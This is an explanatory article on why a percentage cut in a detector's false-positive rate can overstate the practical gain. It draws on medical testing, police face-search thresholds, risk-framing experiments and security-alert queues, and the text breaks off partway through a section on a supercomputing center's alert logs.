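# Relative reductions in error rates: how a percentage cut in false positives can overstate the practical gain

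## What a percentage cut in a false-positive rate says and leaves out

A detector is any procedure that examines cases one by one and flags some of them for attention. Examples include blood tests, spam filters, and software for analyzing mammograms or detecting intruders on a computer network. All of them sometimes flag harmless cases, called false positives, and miss real ones. When developers reduce false positives, they usually report the improvement as a percentage, such as 40% fewer false positives or a false-positive rate 90% lower than before.

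A percentage cut in a false-positive rate can accurately compare the old rate with the new one, but it doesn't show how large either rate is. A fall from 10% to 5% is a 50% cut, and so is a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. In a million cases, the first prevents about 50,000 false alarms and the second about 500. Working out the practical gain takes a few more numbers, which need careful names because several are easy to mix up.

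### The four outcomes of a detector

A case either has the condition the detector looks for (a disease, an attack, a forbidden request) or lacks it, and the detector either flags the case or lets it pass. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* (Balayla, 2020) sets out the four possible outcomes in the usual two-by-two table. The version below uses invented numbers for a detector that examines a million cases, 1 in 1,000 of which have the condition.

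| | Real cases | Harmless or healthy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 100 (missed cases) | 989,010 (true negatives) |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real, here 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector catches, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Medical papers more often give the specificity, which is the share of healthy people whom the test clears, or one minus the false-positive rate. "False positive" and "false alarm" mean the same thing.

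Those three rates are shares of the cases that go into the detector. For someone looking at a new flag, the useful number is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real. In the table it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. The flag rate, the share of all cases that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, is 1.09%.

These shares are very easy to confuse. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that comes back positive in about 86% of patients who have the disease. The 86% is a share of the patients with cancer, not of the positive results, so it doesn't show that a patient who tests positive almost certainly has cancer, though many people would take it to. People can likewise misread a false-positive rate of 1% to mean that 1 in 100 alarms is false,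 but in the table 92 in 100 are.

The starting rate is the false-positive rate before the reported change. It is unrelated to the base rate, despite the similar name. The threshold is the score above which a detector flags a case. Operational burden is the work, delay or harm caused by the alarms people must handle in a given period.

### Percent and percentage points

The relative reduction in a rate is the fall divided by the starting rate. The absolute reduction is the old rate minus the new one, in percentage points or as cases per thousand or per million. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, make the same distinction between ratio measures and difference measures for clinical trials.

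In everyday language, people often confuse a percentage change with a change in percentage points. *Percentages and percentage points*, a style page from Britain's Office for National Statistics, gives the example of a value of 10%, which becomes 9% if it falls by 1 percentage point but 9.9% if it falls by 1%. So "the false-positive rate fell by 5%" could describe a drop from 10% to 9.5% or, if the writer meant percentage points, from 10% to 5%.

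The absolute reduction produced by a given percentage cut depends on the starting rate. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 10*, a guide to reading medical reviews, compares two groups of patients whose risk falls by half. In the high-risk group the risk goes from 100 per 1,000 to 50, and in the low-risk group from 10 per 1,000 to 5. The treatment therefore prevents ten times as many bad outcomes per 1,000 patients in the high-risk group. Likewise, halving a false-positive rate prevents more false alarms when the starting rate is higher.

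### From rates to alarms

Write N for the number of cases, p for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. There are N(1−p) harmless cases, and the detector flags a share f of them:

false alarms = N(1−p)f

There are Np real cases, and the detector catches a share s of them, which makes Nps true alarms. The positive predictive value is true alarms divided by all alarms. N appears in every term and cancels:

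positive predictive value = sp / (sp + (1−p)f)

Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, give this formula for medical tests. Machine-learning researchers call it "precision". *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses that name and points out that precision collapses when real cases are rare, unless the false-positive rate is also very low. This happens because when p is tiny, 1−p is nearly 1, so harmless cases far outnumber real ones, and flagging even a small share of the harmless cases produces many more false alarms than true ones.

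There is a second form that makes the effect of a cut much easier to see. Divide true alarms by false alarms instead of by all alarms, and the result is the odds that a flag is real:

odds that a flag is real = (s/f) × (p/(1−p))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The first factor, s/f, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the detector flags a real case than a harmless one. The second factor is the odds that a case is real before testing. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

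Altman and Bland use a study of liver scans to show how a test's predictive value depends on how common the condition is. Three quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver, so the odds before the scan were 3 to 1. The scan had a sensitivity of 0.895 and a specificity of 0.628, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.41. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives odds of 7.22 to 1 after an abnormal scan, or a predictive value of 88%. In a clinic where only a quarter of patients have the abnormality, the predictive value would drop to 45%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

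### The same cut from three starting rates

The table shows the effect of halving the invented detector's false-positive rate from three starting rates. As before, the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and screens a million cases with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, so it raises 900 true alarms throughout.

| False-positive rate | False alarms removed | All alarms, before and after | Fall in all alarms | Positive predictive value |
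|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 5% | 49,950 | 100,800 → 50,850 | 50% | 0.9% → 1.8% |
| 1% → 0.5% | 4,995 | 10,890 → 5,895 | 46% | 8% → 15% |
| 0.1% → 0.05% | about 500 | 1,899 → about 1,400 | 26% | 47% → 64% |

Halving a 10% false-positive rate removes a hundred times as many false alarms as halving a 0.1% rate, but that doesn't make it a hundred times as useful. At 10%, someone working through the alarms has to check about 112 of them to find a real case. Halving the rate reduces that to about 56, which saves a lot of labor, but any single alarm is still almost certainly false. At 0.1%, halving the rate removes few alarms but raises the chance that an alarm is real from slightly under one half to nearly two in three. If an alarm leads automatically to surgery or an arrest, that second improvement might well matter more. Which cut is more useful depends on whether the problem is the number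 of alarms or how far anyone can trust each one.

The column for all alarms is probably the most surprising. If a detector's false-positive rate starts at 0.1% and is halved, the queue shrinks by only 26%, because the 900 true alarms, which made up almost half the original queue, still have to be handled. In general, the percentage fall in total alarms equals the relative reduction in false positives multiplied by the share of alarms that were false at the start. Here that share was 53%, and half of 53% is about 26%. Total alarms fall by almost the full advertised percentage only if the detector was poor to begin with, so that nearly all its alarms were false.

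### What does follow from the percentage

A percentage cut in the false-positive rate is a legitimate measure. If the number of harmless cases coming in and the mix of cases stay the same, false alarms fall by exactly that percentage, however many there were. A hospital that knows it had 200 false alarms last month can expect about 100 after a 50% cut, without knowing the base rate or the sensitivity.

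In the odds form, halving f while the threshold and sensitivity stay the same doubles s/f, and so doubles the odds that a flag is real, at any base rate. In the example, the odds go from 1 to 111 to 1 to 55.5 when the false-positive rate starts at 10%, and from 0.9 to 1.8 when it starts at 0.1%. The predictive value nearly doubles only when it is small, because it can't exceed 100%. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* describes a heart-rhythm test that catches 79% of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and falsely flags 20.5% of people without it. At a base rate of 8.4%, testing a thousand people produces 66 true alarms and 188 false ones, a predictive value of 26%. Halving the false-positive rate would double the odds and raise the predictive value to about 41%.

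Cutting false positives is also often the most effective way for a developer to raise the predictive value. Balayla notes that slight changes in specificity affect it more than changes in sensitivity do. The difference is large when the condition is rare. If the makers of the invented detector, at a 1% false-positive rate, raise its sensitivity from 90% to 100%, the predictive value rises only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate instead, a change of half a percentage point, raises it to 15.3%.

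### The starting rate and the volume

The number of false alarms depends on f and N, and a relative reduction gives neither. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which evaluates software that looks for early cancerous change in the gullet, warns that a low false-positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when real cases are rare. It also finds that several standard summary scores for detectors do not reflect the burden of false alarms.

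Even a very low false-positive rate can affect many people when enough cases are checked. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a surveillance system with a false-alert rate of 0.0226% per person, which would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. Cutting that rate by 50% would reduce the number to about 113, but expanding the system to a second city of the same size would bring the total back to about 226, even though the rate would still be 50% lower.

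### Missed cases

A detector usually produces a score, and its operators choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false positives without improving the detector, but the detector then misses more real cases. A reported cut in false positives may therefore come from a better detector or from the same detector at a stricter threshold, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

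The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the trade-off unusually clearly. The laboratory tested the face-search software that British police use to compare a photograph of an unknown person with stored custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not. A false positive here is a search for an absent person that returns somebody. The table shows the results at each step up in the threshold, with the reductions calculated from the laboratory's rates.

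| Threshold | False-positive rate | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Rise in true matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.75 | 32.6% → 13.1% | 60% | 19.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.75 → 0.80 | 13.1% → 2.7% | 79% | 10.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.80 → 0.85 | 2.7% → 0.2% | 93% | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.85 → 0.90 | 0.2% → 0.0% | 100% | 0.2 points | 5.5 points |

Each step produces a larger relative reduction but removes fewer false matches and misses more correct ones. A vendor that went from 0.85 to 0.90 could announce that it had eliminated all false positives in this test. The change would have removed about eight false results and lost about 190 correct ones.

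Police forces have faced this trade-off in practice. Police chiefs ordered a higher threshold after learning in September 2024 that the software made more errors for some groups than for others, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. Those percentages include both correct and incorrect matches, so it isn't clear how many useful leads were lost. The laboratory tested mostly good-quality photographs, and it cautions that images in police work vary and may need a different threshold. A stricter setting could easily lose more true matches on blurred camera footage than it did in the test.

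The starting rate also affects this trade-off. Suppose the invented detector halves its false-positive rate by raising the threshold, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, so it misses another 100 real cases. If the false-positive rate started at 10%, the detector avoids about 500 false alarms for each additional missed case. If it started at 0.1%, the detector avoids about five. Many people would accept the trade-off at 500 to one but not at five to one, at least when the missed cases are cancers.

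Some industries build this limit into the measure. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) concerns factories where a machine flags suspect circuit boards and a second program filters out false alarms before people inspect the rest. It scores the program on how much inspection it saves and on its slip rate, the rate at which defective boards escape inspection. One metric turns negative if the slip rate exceeds a set maximum, however much inspection the program saves.

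### The share of the work

Even a correct count of alarms doesn't measure the burden they create, because one false alarm may take a click to dismiss and another may lead to a biopsy. British police run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), and a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at any potential match before anyone acts on it. They review true matches as well as false ones, so a cut in false positives reduces only part of their work.

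False alarms may also be a small part of a team's work. If they take up 10% of the week, a 50% cut frees 5% of the week, and a 90% cut frees 9%. If they take up most of the week, the same cuts change the job substantially. Estimating the saving requires knowing how long the team spent handling false alarms before the change, which can't be learned from testing the detector.

### Who bears the errors

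A false-positive rate is an average, and the rates for particular groups can differ widely from it. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory measured a rate of 2.7% over all searches for people who were not in the database. The rate was 0.04% for photographs of White people, 5.5% for Black people, and 9.9% for Black women. Such an error usually harms someone in the database whose face comes up as a candidate, rather than the person in the photograph. The candidate is most often from the same demographic group as the person in the photograph, and may then become a suspect.

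Raising the threshold to 0.85 cuts the overall rate by 93%. The rate for Black women falls from 9.9% to 1.2%, which is a large absolute gain. But their rate goes from a little under four times the average to about six times, although the laboratory considers the differences at 0.85 too small to be statistically significant. The laboratory also says that, in general, a higher threshold makes false matches rarer for every group while increasing the relative imbalance between groups.

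When the false-positive rate falls by the same percentage in two groups, the ratio of false alerts between them stays the same. Pollanen models two neighborhoods, each with 100,000 innocent residents, where the police watch one much more closely than the other. The system produces about 1,400 false alerts in the lightly watched neighborhood and 32,300 in the other. Halving the rate in both would still leave over 16,000 false alerts in the closely watched neighborhood, about 23 times as many as in the other.

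## Experiments on how people read relative and absolute figures

Someone who reads only that a detector raises "50% fewer false alarms" has to judge the claim without knowing the starting rate. Medical researchers have studied how people judge such claims since at least the early 1990s, mostly using drug trials, because a writer can truthfully describe the same trial in several ways. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, describe the same result to each group in different words, and ask how good the treatment is or whether they would take it. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

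### One result in several wordings

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of these experiments by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, explains the usual wordings with an osteoporosis drug. Over three years, 10% of untreated people break a hip, compared with 5% of people who take the drug. A writer can describe this as a relative reduction of 50%, an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points, or a "number needed to treat" of 20, meaning that 20 people must take the drug for three years for one of them to avoid a fracture. The number needed to treat equals one divided by the absolute reduction.

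Halving a detector's false-positive rate from 10% to 5% avoids one false alarm for every 20 harmless cases it examines. Halving the rate from 0.1% to 0.05% avoids one for every 2,000.

*Measured enthusiasm* (Naylor, Chen and Strauss, 1992) tested how 100 doctors at Toronto teaching hospitals rated results from a trial of gemfibrozil, a cholesterol drug. It presented three outcomes of the trial as if each came from a separate study. Half the doctors saw relative reductions and half saw absolute ones, and all rated the treatments on an 11-point scale from harmful to very effective. Doctors who saw relative reductions gave higher ratings, but by no more than 0.6 points.

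The gap was much bigger when the doctors read that 77 people had to take a drug for five years to prevent one heart attack. On average, they rated this result 2.3 points lower than the same result given as a relative reduction and 1.8 points lower than when given as an absolute reduction, even though preventing one heart attack in 77 people is an absolute reduction of 1.3 percentage points. The doctors were a convenience sample, so other doctors' average ratings may differ, but random assignment makes the comparison between wordings fairly trustworthy.

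Perneger and Agoritsas (2011) ran a larger experiment with 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients. They described an imaginary trial in which 4% of patients died on a new drug and 6% on an old one. Some participants read those death rates, others read that 96% survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, and others read the relative reduction in deaths (a third). The survival rates gave the weakest impression of benefit and the relative reduction gave the strongest, according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011). As the title suggests, doctors were as susceptible to the effect as patients.

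If a detector's false-positive rate falls from 6% to 4%, its developer could say that specificity rose from 94% to 96%, which sounds like a small refinement to a product that already worked, or that there are "a third fewer false alarms," which sounds like a much better product.

The contrast can be starker when the baseline risk is low. A drug that halves the risk of death from 2% to 1% raises the chance of survival only from 98% to 99%. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, warns that relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones, particularly when the baseline risk is small. The warning also applies to the many detectors that already have low false-positive rates.

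Wording also affects whether patients say they would accept treatment. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes research on people with high blood pressure. Few would have refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction, but 23% would have refused when they saw an absolute reduction, 32% when they saw a number needed to treat, and 56% when they saw their own probability of benefiting.

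### The pooled evidence

Cochrane's reviewers combined 35 studies containing 83 comparisons. They expressed each effect as a standardized mean difference, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means a higher score for the format named first, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

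| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative vs. absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction vs. number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction vs. number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

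The effect of 0.66 on persuasiveness is substantial. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of the people who saw the absolute one.

On average, people understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but the relative ones persuaded them more. So a reader might correctly explain what "50% fewer" means and still be too impressed by it. The evidence on understanding is weak, though. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a moderate advantage for either format, and the guide for writers of decision aids concludes that relative figures do reduce understanding.

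The table also complicates the case for using the number needed to treat. In Toronto, it lowered doctors' ratings of the drug far more than an absolute reduction did, and Naylor and his colleagues wanted researchers to use such measures more often. Across the pooled studies, it was no less persuasive than the absolute reduction, and people understood it less well. Some people who rate a drug lower after seeing this number may therefore have misunderstood it rather than judged the drug more soberly.

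The review rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because results differed between studies. Much of that variation seems to come from the exact wording of the relative and absolute figures. All of the comparisons recorded what people said about hypothetical treatments, and none measured what they prescribed or took. None of the studies included policymakers. Like the Swiss experiment, the review found no overall difference between health professionals and the public.

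The reviewers' search ended in 2007. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 100 studies and also found that relative differences influenced people more than absolute ones.

Printing both rates is a fairly simple remedy. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* describes an earlier review in which people judged a treatment more accurately when shown the percentage of patients affected with and without it than when shown a relative reduction. For a detector, that means writing "from 1% to 0.5%", not just "50% lower".

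### From treatments to detectors

Most of these experiments concern the benefits of treatment rather than a detector's errors. The most relevant ones test how well people interpret diagnostic or screening results. In those experiments, Cochrane's reviewers found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages, with a standardized difference of 0.69. Natural frequencies are counts from one imagined group of people or cases, such as "of 10,890 flagged cases, 900 are real".

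*Communicating study results to our patients* describes an example from the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer in which only 1 of 24 physicians answered a clinical problem correctly when given the statistics as probabilities, compared with 16 of 24 when given natural frequencies. Natural frequencies are counts that already include the base rate, which makes the problem easier. With percentages, the reader has to combine the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate correctly.

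Those experiments deal with a single test result, whereas a claim of "50% fewer false positives" compares two versions of a test. The framing effect probably carries over to such claims, since the arithmetic is identical and the starting rate is also missing. But it may well be weaker for a security analyst who handles the alarms every week, and so roughly knows the starting rate, than for a purchasing manager or journalist who has never seen them.

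### Why proportions are persuasive

One possible explanation is that people assume a starting risk that is far too high. In one experiment, 470 patients waiting at a rural clinic chose between two equally effective drugs for an imaginary serious disease. About 57% chose the drug whose benefit was given in relative terms, 15% chose the one with the absolute figure, and 16% had no preference. Their answers to further questions suggested that they ignored the underlying risk and reasoned as if it were 100%. A reader who made this mistake about a detector would think that a 50% cut in false positives spares half of all harmless cases from being flagged, when it might spare only 1 in 2,000.

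Many people favor the larger proportion even when they have all the numbers, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 162 students to rate plans to fly a water-purification system to Rwandan refugee camps. The system would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. It would meet 45% of the need for clean water in a camp of 11,000 and 2% in a camp of 250,000. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59% of the time. The researchers excluded students who wrongly believed that the system would save more people in the small camps, so that mistake doesn't account for the gap.

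The students also gave somewhat higher ratings when other countries were already meeting much of the need. In one large camp the plane raised the share of need met from 5% to 7%, and in another from 93% to 95%. Both are gains of two points, but the unmet need falls by only 2% in the first camp and by 29% in the second. If people judge error rates similarly, a cut from a rate close to zero will look better than an equal absolute cut from a higher rate. However, the effect here was small (average ratings of 5.73 and 5.27), and students were almost equally willing to send the plane in both cases.

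People give more weight to the absolute number of lives saved when they compare treatments side by side. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked another 165 students how many lives a medical treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Among them, the median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The same students then ranked three treatments side by side. About 60% ranked them by lives saved, even though the treatment that saved the most lives prevented only 7% of deaths from its disease. Only 16% ranked them by the proportion of deaths prevented.

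Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, found that people can favor the larger proportion over the larger number of lives saved even when they compare options directly. He asked 44 students to choose between pairs of programs, such as one that saves 225 of 300 people and one that saves 230 of 920. In 48% of responses, students leaned toward the program that saved the larger proportion but fewer people. More people chose by proportion than in the ranking task, possibly because the difference of five lives is small beside the contrast between 75% and 25%. In the ranking task, the best treatment saved twice as many people as the worst.

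Many people who choose this way don't seem to endorse it on reflection. In a second experiment, Bartels asked 70 students afterward how much weight each consideration should have, and 49 rated the number saved as more important than the proportion. The habit also extends to everyday decisions. When he asked students what discount on a $20 calculator would be as attractive as $10 off a $100 jacket, or the reverse, about a third matched the percentages instead of the dollars, which makes $2 off the calculator as good as $10 off the jacket.

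People may favor higher proportions partly because they answer hastily. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, gave 100 students choices such as saving all 10 people in a small burning house or some of the 100 people in a large one. When both options saved 10 people, students chose the higher proportion 62% of the time. That fell to 35% when choosing the large house saved 11. The students who still preferred the higher proportion tended to answer faster and to make more mistakes on a separate task about the odds of drawing a winning ball. These are correlations, so they don't prove that slowing people down would change their choices.

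The preference isn't universal, either. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the refugee experiments with 4,799 people in total. They reproduced the water-plane result twice. In the other experiment, participants compared each program with an unrelated project, and the original study found a mild preference for saving 4,500 people in a small camp over 4,500 in a large one. Three attempts to repeat it found the opposite. The appeal of a large proportion seems to depend heavily on how people make the comparison, so a large percentage won't necessarily sway every reader.

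Paying attention to proportions is sometimes correct. Bartels gives the example of Milwaukee, where many people fell ill in 1993 after the parasite *Cryptosporidium* contaminated the water supply. The treatment plants were removing about 99% of the parasites, and the city allocated $89 million for upgrades, including one to raise the removal rate to 99.999%. Bartels calls the absolute improvement quite small, since it is less than one percentage point. But the share of parasites that got through would fall from 1% to 0.001%, a thousandfold reduction. For a volume as large as a city's water supply, the relative change describes the benefit better than the difference in percentage points.

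### Doubled risks and the 1995 pill warning

Relative figures can exaggerate harms as well as benefits. In October 1995, Britain's drug-safety committee warned that newer "third-generation" contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of a blood clot compared with older pills, and news reports repeated the claim. The absolute risk was about 1 in 7,000 women a year on the older pills and about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. Many women stopped taking the pill, and abortions in England and Wales, which had been declining, rose by around 13,000 the following year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either type of pill, so some of the women who stopped faced a greater risk than before.

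The evidence for the rise in abortions is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other causes could have contributed. The reversal was so sudden, though, that the warning is the most likely main cause. It is much less certain that the word "doubled" was to blame, because an urgent official announcement about blood clots might have frightened many women even if it had given the absolute figures.

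Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, tested a similar choice in an experiment. In a telephone survey of 952 randomly selected adults in Michigan, interviewers described an imaginary drug that prevents a bone disease. About 67% of respondents said they would recommend it to a female friend. Fewer would do so after learning that it also increased the risk of breast cancer, and the drop was significantly larger when interviewers gave the added risk in relative terms. This result makes it plausible that the wording worsened the British scare, but advising a friend about an imaginary drug is a very different decision from stopping one's own contraception.

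### What reporting rules require

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a medical journal standard first published in 1996, sets out the minimum information that a report of a randomized trial should contain. For binary outcomes, meaning events that either happen or don't, the checklist in the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) requires "presentation of both absolute and relative effect size".

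The requirement is part of CONSORT item 26, which also calls for the result in each group, the number of participants in each analysis and a measure of precision such as a confidence interval. A false alarm is a binary outcome, so the requirement would apply to a randomized trial of a screening program that counted false alarms among its primary or secondary outcomes. The trial report would have to give the rate in each group and both the absolute and relative reductions, not just a statement that false positives fell by 50%.

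But many claims about detectors don't come from randomized trials. Developers often run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and compare the errors. Studies of diagnostic accuracy have a separate reporting guideline, STARD, and an extension for artificial intelligence, STARD-AI. These are standards for research papers, and a company that advertises a better spam filter or intrusion detector doesn't have to follow them.

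## Intrusion detection and the daily alert queue

An intrusion detection system is software that reads records of activity on a computer network and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In large organizations, analysts review the alarms, usually in a team called a security operations center. Attacks are so rare among the records that even after a 90% cut in false positives, almost all the alarms in the analysts' queue can still be false, and the queue can still be far too long to read.

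### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how low a false-positive rate has to be before most alarms are real. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. Each day, the computers write about a million audit records, which log what users and programs did. There are about two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms.

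So 20 of the million records come from attacks, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Suppose the detector catches all 20. The table shows what happens at four false-positive rates, each 90% lower than the one before.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
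| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 20 | 67% |

A company that lowered its detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% could truthfully advertise a 90% cut. The officer would get 9,000 fewer false alarms a day, but 98% of the remaining alarms would still be false. Of the four false positive rates in the table, only 1 in 100,000 makes most alarms real. At that rate, 58% of alarms are real even if the detector catches only 70% of the attack records.

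In the table, every record is a separate case. Axelsson instead groups the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, so an intrusion sets off one alarm rather than ten. This divides all the counts by ten and leaves the percentages unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the officer gets about 100 false alarms and two true ones a day.

### Whether people stop believing the alarms

One security officer might just manage to read 102 alarms in a day. But in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were nearly always false, even with enough time to investigate them all. He thought operators would lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet done such experiments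 in computer security.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the idea two decades later with 51 volunteers from computing courses, mailing lists and the IT security office at a university in North Carolina. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities, and decided which ones to pass on to a senior analyst. The share of false alarms was 50% for one group and 86% for the other.

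The typical participant caught about 85% of the real attacks in both groups. People who saw more false alarms took about 40% longer, and only 33% of the alarms they passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group. This is a drop of 47 percentage points, or a relative fall of 59%, though the paper's abstract gives it as 47%.

Most of the drop is arithmetic. The group with fewer false alarms passed on roughly a fifth of them. Someone who did the same with 43 false alarms and 7 real ones would pass on about nine false alarms and six real ones, so only 40% of the alarms passed on would be real. The extra time is better evidence that a noisy detector affects how people work.

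The experiment gives little support to the idea that people catch fewer attacks when most alarms are false. But it lasted under an hour, and one alarm in seven was real even in the noisier queue. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Axelsson's officer would see one real alarm in fifty, day after day. The paper cites an earlier experiment on phishing emails in which people became worse at catching attacks only when 99% of the emails were harmless, so Axelsson's prediction may still hold for very noisy detectors.

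### What staff can read

Even an officer who takes every alarm seriously can read only a limited number of them. Ryu and Rhee (2008), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems Under a Resource Constraint*, criticize models of intrusion detection for assuming that staff respond to every alarm without delay. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, or five minutes each, which is about 100 in an eight-hour day.

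Suppose the officer reads 100 alarms a day, chosen at random, and each attack raises one alarm. With 10,000 alarms in the queue, the officer finds about 1% of the attacks. If a better detector cuts the queue by 90%, to 1,000, the officer finds about 10%. If the queue is instead cut by a third, from 150 alarms to 100, the officer goes from finding about two thirds of the attacks to finding all of them. With a 90% cut from 100 alarms to 10, the officer finds no more attacks but frees most of the day.

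The largest gains in attacks found come as the queue gets close to a length the staff can finish. If people give up on a queue they have no hope of finishing, nearly all of the benefit comes when the queue becomes short enough to finish. A smaller cut that gets it to that length then helps more than a larger cut that leaves it too long, which achieves almost nothing.

In an extreme example, Erbacher considers an organization that receives 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and a detector that falsely flags 0.37% of them. It would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy 37,000 analysts on every shift. A 90% cut would remove nearly 400,000 false alarms an hour, but the organization would still need about 3,700 analysts on every shift. The numbers are this large partly because every packet counts as a separate case. Erbacher notes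 that analyzing whole sessions causes less of a problem.

### A claim of 1,750 fewer false alerts an hour

In *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention*, Hossan, Rubel and colleagues (2025) built a detector from two kinds of neural network, one that looks for patterns within a network connection and one that follows sequences. It falsely flagged about 2.0% of harmless connections, compared with 5.5% for a random forest, a simpler and older method. That is a relative reduction of 64%.

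Hossan and his colleagues also calculate the number of false alerts, which many reports of a percentage cut leave out. At 50,000 connections an hour, false alerts would fall from 2,750 to 1,000. They call this the difference between an overwhelmed team and "one that can function."

If each analyst clears 12 alerts an hour, though, 1,000 false alerts an hour would keep about 83 analysts busy at all times, down from 229. An organization that already had 229 analysts on duty would save a lot of money. But a team of nine could clear only 108 alerts an hour, even if all nine worked at once. For that team to keep up, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, which is 96% below the original 5.5%.

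This estimate depends heavily on how long each alert takes to review. Participants in the login experiment needed at most 21 seconds per alarm on average, and at that speed six people could handle 1,000 an hour. But the experiment put each alarm's details on one page, with a short guide to interpreting them, while analysts often have to gather evidence from several systems. Some researchers argue that analysts can dismiss most false positives at a glance, but Erbacher objects that nobody ever validates this.

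The 5.5% starting rate comes from another model that the researchers tested on the same data, so it doesn't describe what any organization was using before. The data date from 2018, and attacks make up nearly 40% of the records. With that mix, about 97% of the new detector's alarms would be real, but the share would fall to about 0.5% if only one connection in 10,000 were an attack. Hossan and his colleagues acknowledge that benchmark results are an upper bound on performance in real use.

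### A measured queue

Security centers rarely publish their alert logs. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022. One network monitoring tool raised all of them, so the center's full queue was longer. The center's security team has nine members.

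The tool raised about 134,700 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. In the later period, the center also had a system that handled 45% of the alerts by automatically blocking their sources, which left about 13,800 a day for people.

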